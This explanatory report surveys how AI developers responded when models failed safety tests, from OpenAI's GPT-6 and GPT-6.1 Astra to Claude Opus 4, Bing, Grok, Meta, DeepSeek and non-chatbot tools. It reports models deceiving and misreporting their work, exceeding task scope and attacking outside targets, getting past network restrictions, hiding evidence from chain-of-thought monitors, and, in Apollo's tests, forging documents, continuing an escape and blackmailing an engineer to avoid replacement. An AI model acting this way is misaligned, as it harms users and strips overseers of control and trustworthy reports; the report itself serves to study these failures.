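In September, after OpenAI's summer repairs, one of its agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems while it investigated. The damage was trivial compared with the Hugging Face break-in, but such a broad pause makes sense if OpenAI was reacting to the failure of its new controls rather than to the damage.

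By then the company had also found other, earlier cases. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists intrusions into Australia's public health insurance system, a German coding forum and a service that distributes Ruby software. It also mentions more than 50 cases in which agents took images that ChatGPT users had supplied and posted them to photo-sharing sites.

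### GPT-6 Astra: a delay and a restricted release

On 6 August, during the summer pauses, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had rated earlier models "High", one level lower.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, without human help, in many important, well-protected real-world systems. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, although it had not yet shown that Astra had reached it. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September,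 so waiting for confirmation would have delayed its response by more than three weeks.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On 18 August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue. OpenAI also delayed the release, and no government seems to have ordered it to. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

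Further testing gave more cause for concern. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. On this version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

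OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level but does not forbid release. The decision therefore depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI judged itself. *Path to Astra* concludes that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but does not give a score the safeguards had to reach.

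Most of the evidence it gives is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while Sol refused 59%. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is a lot for a model with these skills. Filters, account monitoring and other safeguards have to stop those requests.

OpenAI also built a test to check whether the Hugging Face failure would recur. It gave each model the hardest tasks from the original cyber evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether the model would attack those instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol pursued the planted targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what seems to be a closely related test.

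The zero is encouraging, but it comes from a test modelled on one incident that OpenAI had studied closely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller improvement in a broader check, a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes the drop to better behaviour, but some of it could in principle come from weaker detection, because the same document says that Astra is better at keeping incriminating information out of its chain of thought.

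UK AISI published less reassuring results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

UK AISI's result and OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope could both be right, although they appear to conflict. OpenAI counted attempts, whereas UK AISI counted completed attacks. A better hacker completes more of the attacks it begins, so Astra could have attempted fewer than Sol and still completed more. Astra may also have learned to behave well only in situations resembling the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever the explanation, completed attacks matter most to somebody worried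 about harm. UK AISI's figures do not predict what customers will see, because customers get Astra with the filters on, but they show how much depends on those filters.

The restrictions at launch were narrow. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to more people working on defence. Accounts that looked risky got a version that refused a wider range of requests. A monitor could pause tasks in ChatGPT or stop them in the API, and OpenAI warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

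OpenAI delayed Astra, revised its safeguards and restricted one set of functions. It released Astra 27 days after the first public warning. The actual delay could have been longer or shorter, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. This is probably the clearest case of a frontier developer cancelling a launch because a model did badly in the company's own safety tests.

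Most of what the public knows comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Digital Trends adds that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. Neither article gives a score or states the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

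The model was otherwise an improvement. It wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is finished. Jain described a trade-off in which an agent must persist through obstacles to be useful, but if it persists through all of them it will eventually get past one that someone put there on purpose. The long-horizon model had shown the same pattern a few months before, when it kept working at its sandbox for an hour after earlier models would have stopped.

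After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users liked the model. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable but had a behaviour problem, and this time the problem blocked the launch. The accounts do not identify the person or committee that made the decision.

OpenAI cancelled this launch even though it had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating less than four weeks earlier. The likeliest explanation is that the two models had different kinds of fault. A developer can deal with dangerous hacking skill by limiting who may use it, because most customers never need it. Limiting access doesn't fix a model that misreports its own work, because the problem affects every customer who gives it a task. OpenAI has not said that this was its reasoning.

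OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling than it might appear. GPT-6 Astra had only just come out and stayed on sale, and OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Engadget reports that the company will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it lost one finished version but kept the most expensive part of the work. September 2026 was also a bad time to release an agent with a known tendency to exceed its authority. Digital Trends notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. OpenAI says that the cancellation was separate from its September training pause. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped the launch in a quieter month, though none of this means that they were a pretext.

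OpenAI had not yet produced a revised model to re-test. Jain said the company would look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. A later pass would not by itself show that the model had become more honest, because rewarding reports that look honest to a grader could instead make the model better at satisfying the grader. To tell the difference, testers would have to compare the model's reports with independent records of what it did, on tasks that OpenAI had not used in training.

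### The shelved sexual-content mode

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to allow erotic conversations for adults, which Altman had announced in October 2025, amid reports of errors in its age checks. The failure was in a safety method rather than a model. The plan relied on telling adults from minors, and each percentage point of minors misclassified as adults would let in 10,000 of every million under-18 users.

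OpenAI made this withdrawal before release, so no customer lost anything they already had, and ChatGPT stayed in service. OpenAI could hardly have restricted access instead, because the age check was the means of restricting it. The age-check errors plausibly contributed to the decision, but the timing alone does not establish how much they mattered.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 suspension and November pause

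Two well-known stops at Anthropic look similar to these cases but should be kept out of a count of responses to failed tests.

The company suspended its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under government pressure, but the model later became available again. When a government presses a developer to stop, the outcome is evidence of the government's influence and very little evidence of how the developer would have responded to a test result on its own, so such cases need a separate category.

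The other stop came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in an essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* adds that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and would now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

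Amodei said that the training delay was a proactive step towards higher standards, and that it was not caused by a safety incident or reasonable concern that one had occurred. He is an executive who gains from appearing cautious, and his company had gone public eleven days earlier. But his denial is the only evidence on whether a bad result prompted the delay, so this section leaves the delay out of its count.

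Amodei said the pause had freed staff to work on safety and monitoring and helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Anthropic therefore found these faults after it stopped, which is the reverse of the usual order. He also said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The press accounts give no standard for judging that progress, so his decision will be as hard to check as OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

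Anthropic did not stop developing AI either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping or pausing development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that companies should slow down enough to do the work safely. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and had updated its most advanced ones, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

### What stopped and what went on

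| Case | Reason | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, before July 2026 | Unauthorised actions during internal use | Staff access, for an unstated period | Development, then limited access with monitoring |
| OpenAI's training, July to August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and existing products |
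| Anthropic's training and testing, summer 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Work on its most capable models |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical cyber capability, first suspected and then confirmed | Internal work below the new security standard; release until 3 September; advanced cyber functions for most users | Work under stricter controls, then general release |
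| OpenAI's most capable systems, September 2026 | An agent got past network restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use during an investigation | GPT-6 Astra's public service |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding authorised scope | The October launch | The base model, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI's sexual-content mode, March 2026 | Reported errors in age checks | The planned feature | ChatGPT |
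| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Government pressure, so not counted | The model, temporarily | Later versions of Fable |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Precaution, so not counted | General release of new advanced models; the next model's training until at least January | Existing models and safety work |

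## Models released or kept in service despite bad test results

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, but developers have also gone ahead after a warning. Critics tend to say that such a developer ignored the test, which is only sometimes true. It may have repaired the model before release, so that customers never got the version that failed, or left the model much as it was and put safeguards around it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did neither when it launched the sycophantic update to GPT-4o over its testers' doubts. An account of each case therefore needs to establish what the developer changed and when.

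### Claude Opus 4: a repaired early version

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. During training, it had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for deception and sabotage. Apollo found so much scheming that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic printed this advice in the model's system card, and news outlets reported it, including Axios in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

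Apollo's tests place a model in a made-up company and let it discover, for instance, that its operators plan to replace it. The testers then see whether it lies, copies itself to another server or deliberately does badly on a test. In the "strong nudge" setting, they give the model a goal and tell it that nothing else matters. In the "no nudge" setting, they only state the goal, and in one test they give it no goal.

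In the most extreme run, the snapshot tried to protect an animal-welfare policy at a fictional farming company. It forged a binding legal commitment from regulators and shareholders, drafted a false press release and wrote scripts meant to restore the policy after the snapshot was replaced. The scripts probably would not have worked, and Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. But it deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied.

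Anthropic accepted the finding. Its staff had seen much the same behaviour and attributed most of it to the snapshot following harmful instructions in its system prompt. They also discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training. In one set of tests, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final model did so at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

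This revision addressed the failure, but Anthropic released the final version without results from Apollo's tests. The company relied on similar scenarios of its own and concluded from them that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models".

Apollo Research published its independent re-test on 19 June 2025, about four weeks after the launch. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the early snapshot with the released model on seven tasks. Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant drop, but still more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With a strong nudge, it did better on four tasks and worse on three, with no significant change overall.

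This pattern is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's diagnosis. If the main fault was too much obedience to the system prompt, the repair should have helped most where the prompt's instructions were strongest, but it helped least there. This may be because Anthropic taught the model to refuse openly harmful instructions, while Apollo's prompts mostly gave it respectable goals, such as promoting renewable energy, and the model came up with the bad methods itself. The repair did help, but only partly, and nobody had measured its effect on Apollo's tests when Anthropic decided to release the model.

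How much this matters depends on how good the original advice was, and Apollo is unsure about that. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which safeguards would be used with it, and its test scenarios were too artificial to predict behaviour in real use. Apollo later wrote that it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic did most of that. It could also have delayed the launch until Apollo had rerun the tests, and the delay would have been well worth it to learn whether the fix worked.

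Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 with some faults it knew it had not fixed. When testers told the model that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on with the escape. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a specific remedy very late, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". Anthropic went ahead because it believed its security would stop a real escape and because the model rarely started one by itself. Another fault appeared in a test where the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was said to share its values. Here Anthropic relied on the rarity of the circumstances, pointing out that it had designed the scenario to leave the model no option except blackmail or accepting its replacement,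 and that such extreme behaviour was otherwise rare.

### Bing: a strange chatbot and a limit on long conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users in February 2023. The chatbot soon produced disturbing conversations, and one with the journalist Kevin Roose went viral.

Microsoft had received at least one warning months earlier. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum after a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal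 report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

The India trial is weak evidence of how often the chatbot misbehaved, because a forum complaint doesn't include a count of normal conversations. But the trial did show that the problem existed before the launch.

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board had not approved the India test. He had also heard that the board learned of Bing's strange behaviour in India and did nothing to stop the wider launch. According to the NZ Herald reprint of the article, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this and said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any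 other OpenAI model.

Shaw did not maintain his denial. A later version of the article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says only that he "initially denied" the claims. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the Indian deployment came before the board's evaluation. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the model itself posed no great risk but skipping the review set a bad precedent. It is therefore fairly well established that Microsoft bypassed the board. The claim that the board knew about the complaints and allowed the launch is weaker, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had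 told him.

Soon after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and its answer. It had reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into an unsuitable tone. Most users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so Microsoft gave up little by imposing the limits. The limits count as a restriction in this report because they made the faulty behaviour harder to reach but did not remove it.

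Microsoft said it was testing in public because internal testing would not typically find such long chats. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, as telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Lab testing does have limits, because millions of users will try things that no test team thinks of. But Microsoft had already run a trial outside the lab, in India, and the complaint from that trial was on the company's own website.

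Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft gradually raised the limit. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported on 31 March that the limit was now 20 turns per session and 200 per day. Microsoft had first reported problems at 15 questions per session, so the higher limit was safe only if the company had improved the model in the meantime.

### Grok: an incomplete fix under pressure from regulators

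Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also available on his social network, X. Around the end of 2025, users were getting it to sexualize photographs of real people, including children.

The main measurement came from an outside research group, AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images it studied showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% were of people presenting as women, and 2% of the images seemed to show someone aged 18 or under. Google's AI model Gemini judged the ages, so the last figure is rough. The study shows the scale of the problem but gives no failure rate, because it measured what people posted and not how often Grok refused.

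British regulators responded within days. The ICO, the data protection authority, said on 7 January 2026 that it had contacted X and xAI. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom noted that sharing intimate images of people without their consent is illegal in the UK, and it urgently asked xAI what it was doing to protect UK users.

Late on 14 January, X announced that it had restricted the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing. Its statement, quoted by Newswav, also promised to block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The limit on generation therefore depends on local law, and gives less protection to a woman in a country without such a law.

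The fix also had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the changes seemed to cover Grok's public replies on X but not the separate Grok assistant on the same site. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. Tests of such a fix should therefore cover every way users can reach the model.

The restrictions on Grok came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Musk had called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship". Crowell & Moring, another law firm, puts the possible fine at £18 million or 10% of global revenue. Ofcom called the restrictions "a welcome development" but said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong (Reuters, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, 2026). The regulators probably influenced the decision more than the images did,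 so the Grok case, like the suspension of Claude Fable 5, is poor evidence of what a developer would do on its own.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

Most of what is known about Meta's case comes from a lawsuit in which New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accuses the company of failing to protect children from online predators. On 16 February 2026, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified as an expert witness about Meta's internal red-teaming.

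Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* lists failure rates from a report of 6 June 2025: 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. A failure means the chatbot broke Meta's content policies. Red-teamers choose their questions to provoke failures, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, but a chatbot that fails more than half of such tests hardly has a working safeguard.

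Meta replied that it had tested the product and, because of the results, never launched it. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reflects that reply. By contrast, NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a note from McCoy's own university, presents the figures as results for Meta's "AI chatbots" in general. If Meta is right, the tests worked as intended, the case is a cancelled launch, like GPT-6.1 Astra, and the very poor results count slightly in the company's favour.

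That reply does not settle what happened with the chatbots teenagers could use. Meta had opened AI Studio, a service for making personalised chatbots, to the public in July 2024, eleven months before the report. McCoy argued that a company should red-team such products before a public launch, particularly when minors will use them. Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, reports that McCoy concluded from internal documents that Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. The June 2025 figures cannot replace the missing tests, because the released chatbots might have done better or worse than the product tested.

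A court filing offers more direct evidence of a warning about a live product. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes the filing, which was made public the month before the trial. Citing internal emails and messages, the state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. Lawyers select documents that help their case, so other messages might put the decision in a better light. If the allegation is accurate, Meta kept a product in use after an internal warning, with its chief executive's knowledge.

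Meta has since paused teenagers' access to AI Studio's chatbots, which restricts the right group. But the lawsuit was already under way, so the pause is weak evidence of how the company weighed its staff's warnings.

### DeepSeek and models that nobody can recall

Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations, and Meta could block teenagers' access, because both companies ran the models on their own servers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models so that anyone can download and run them.

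In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) against four American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the companies' services. It therefore tested the models without any filters DeepSeek might add for its customers.

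DeepSeek's models did poorly on the safety tests. Its agents were 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey an attacker in tests of agent hijacking, where the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords inside the simulation. GovConExec also reports that DeepSeek's models answered 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, perhaps for different groups of requests.

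CAISI is not neutral. NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and in the same evaluation CAISI also criticised DeepSeek's models for their cost and for repeating Chinese government positions. But because DeepSeek published the weights, anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and repeat the tests.

DeepSeek cannot withdraw the models because it published their weights. Copies that people have already downloaded keep working on their own computers, with no account or connection that DeepSeek could cut off. Removing the official download would only slow down new users, who could get the weights from somebody else. By contrast, when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's attack, customers did not have to do anything.

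CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since the start of 2025. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that, by some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public repositories outnumber those from the major American providers combined. Someone who retrains a DeepSeek model for customer service may unknowingly inherit its vulnerability to hijacking, and DeepSeek may not know that this person exists.

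The developer can still take the faulty model off its own service or add filters there. It can warn users publicly and advise them how to protect themselves, for example by not giving an agent access to passwords. It can also ask the large hosting sites to attach the warning to the file. The most effective step is probably to publish a safer model that also performs better, since users then have a selfish reason to switch. But none of this stops a malicious user from keeping the old file, which they may prefer because its refusals are weak.

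A bad test result is therefore most useful before a developer releases the weights. After that, it can mainly help improve the next model. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which another Chinese developer published in June 2026, suggests that such improvement can happen across an industry. CAISI found the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. However, GLM-5.2 still helped develop working cyberattacks despite its safeguards, which blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards did. CAISI also judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so faults in its safeguards matter more than DeepSeek's did.

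### The Epic sepsis model

Medical researchers can compare a model's warning with what happened to the patient, whereas claims about chatbots are hard to check against real harm. The best-documented example is a sepsis alarm from Epic, an American company that makes hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic's model is a prediction tool, much simpler than a frontier model, and hospitals decide whether to use it, so the comparison with frontier developers is only an analogy.

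Researchers usually score such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, it missed two in three patients who developed sepsis (33% sensitivity) and raised false alarms for 17% of those who did not (83% specificity).

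That false-alarm rate is worse than it sounds, because few patients have sepsis. In Michigan it was about 7% of stays. Among 1,000 stays there would be 70 with sepsis, of which the model would catch about 23. It would also sound a false alarm for 17% of the other 930, or about 158:

23 / (23 + 158) ≈ 0.13

Only about one alarm in eight would be right, so doctors may start to ignore all the alarms.

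Later research gave an average similar to the single hospital system's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figures may therefore have been honest results from hospitals where the model worked well.

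Hospitals continued to use Epic's sepsis alarms after the 2021 result. Epic developed a second version, and researchers kept testing the company's predictions in new settings. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), for example, covers two county emergency departments. How long each hospital kept the first version is harder to establish. Many hospitals install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and those that never measure the alarm's accuracy have little reason to switch it off.

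The second version has since had a large outside test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four major American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, all well above the first version's average of 0.65. A gap this large probably reflects a real improvement, though some of it could come from the choice of hospitals or the scoring method. For instance, using each patient's highest score over a whole stay may overstate the accuracy of a model whose scores doctors see one at a time.

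The revised model still raised many alarms, and a low share of them were correct. Its accuracy also still varied a lot between institutions. Even with a higher AUC, a model that looks for a rare condition can raise many false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some of the alerts. A hospital that silences alerts without testing the model first cannot know how many of those alerts were for real cases of sepsis.

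## Safety methods that failed a test: which were dropped and which stayed

Epic answered the criticism of its sepsis model by building a better version. An AI developer can also improve a safety method that does badly in a test, but its incentives are different because withdrawing a model loses sales, while dropping a safety method usually saves money. Dropping the method may, however, leave nothing to prevent the harm it was meant to address. OpenAI dropped its tool for detecting AI-written text, and a Google DeepMind team cut back its work on a technique for examining a model's internals. Developers still read models' chains of thought and use refusal training and filters, despite repeated bad results.

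### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free web tool that estimated whether an AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) suggested that good detectors could help against misinformation campaigns, academic cheating and chatbots that pose as people. The detector was a language model that OpenAI had trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI.

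OpenAI published poor results for its detector of AI-written text on the day it launched. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it detected 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if a teacher checked 100 essays, 20 of them written by an AI, the tool would flag about 5 of the 20 and about 7 of the 80 written by students, so most of the flagged essays would be human-written. The detector might have done better on ordinary essays, and OpenAI says it adjusted the web version to keep false alarms low.

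OpenAI had warned that the detector was "not fully reliable", did very badly on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and should not be the main basis for a decision. On 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, the company withdrew it because of "its low rate of accuracy". Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available* reported that OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note added to the original post, while the tool's page showed only an error message.

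OpenAI gave no new accuracy figures with the note, and the old figures had been public from the start, so a new bad test result may not have prompted the withdrawal. OpenAI had released the tool partly to find out whether an imperfect detector was still useful, and it presumably concluded that this one was not.

The detector was easy to withdraw because it was a separate web page, so removing it didn't affect ChatGPT, and OpenAI had never claimed that it worked well. The company had no better detector ready and promised only more research into how to trace where text comes from. But teachers could manage without the tool, and given the rate of false accusations, many were probably better off without it.

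### Sparse autoencoders and the harmful-intent test

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely means anything to a person, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to translate these lists into something readable. It has a dictionary of patterns, called latents, which can contain more than 100,000 entries. For each list of activations x, it chooses a few patterns d, gives each one a strength f, and adds them up:

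x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with almost every f equal to zero

Training penalises the autoencoder for any difference between the rebuilt list and the original, and also for using many patterns at once. The second penalty makes it "sparse". Researchers hoped each pattern would then match one concept a person could name, such as violence or a question mark, and that they could see which concepts a model was using at any moment.

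Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a practical job at least nearly as well as simpler methods, and published their results in March 2025. They had invested heavily in the technique and had released a large set of autoencoders for others to use, so they had good reason to want it to succeed.

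The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. A probe takes very little compute to run and needs no dictionary of concepts.

The team took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. It also made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. To classify these correctly, a detector had to respond to what the user wanted rather than to alarming words. The team ran all the requests through Gemma 2, a small Google model with public weights, and recorded its activations partway through the network.

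It then trained its detectors on 4,046 of these examples. Some were linear probes on the raw activations, and others were limited to between one and 50 of the autoencoder's patterns. The team tested them all on 1,014 similar examples, then on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The second test mattered most because real attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

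The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC (the measure researchers used for Epic's sepsis alarm) of 1.0 on familiar examples and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single pattern from the autoencoder could not properly separate even the training examples. A detector with about 20 patterns did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had expected it to do better than the probe on new examples, because it thought a detector built from a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training set. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

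One reason may be that the autoencoder discarded information the probe needed. In a follow-up test, the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. The probe's AUC was almost unchanged on familiar examples but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. Among the patterns that best separated the two collections, the researchers found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, which they acknowledge was slightly unfair to the autoencoders because the correction also helped the linear probe.

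The team paused its basic research on sparse autoencoders, which it said were "unlikely to be a magic bullet", but kept them as a tool for tasks such as finding faults in data. It therefore restricted the method and partly withdrew the claim. The team said the harmful-intent test alone would not have been enough for this decision, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results on different tasks.

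### Who went on using sparse autoencoders

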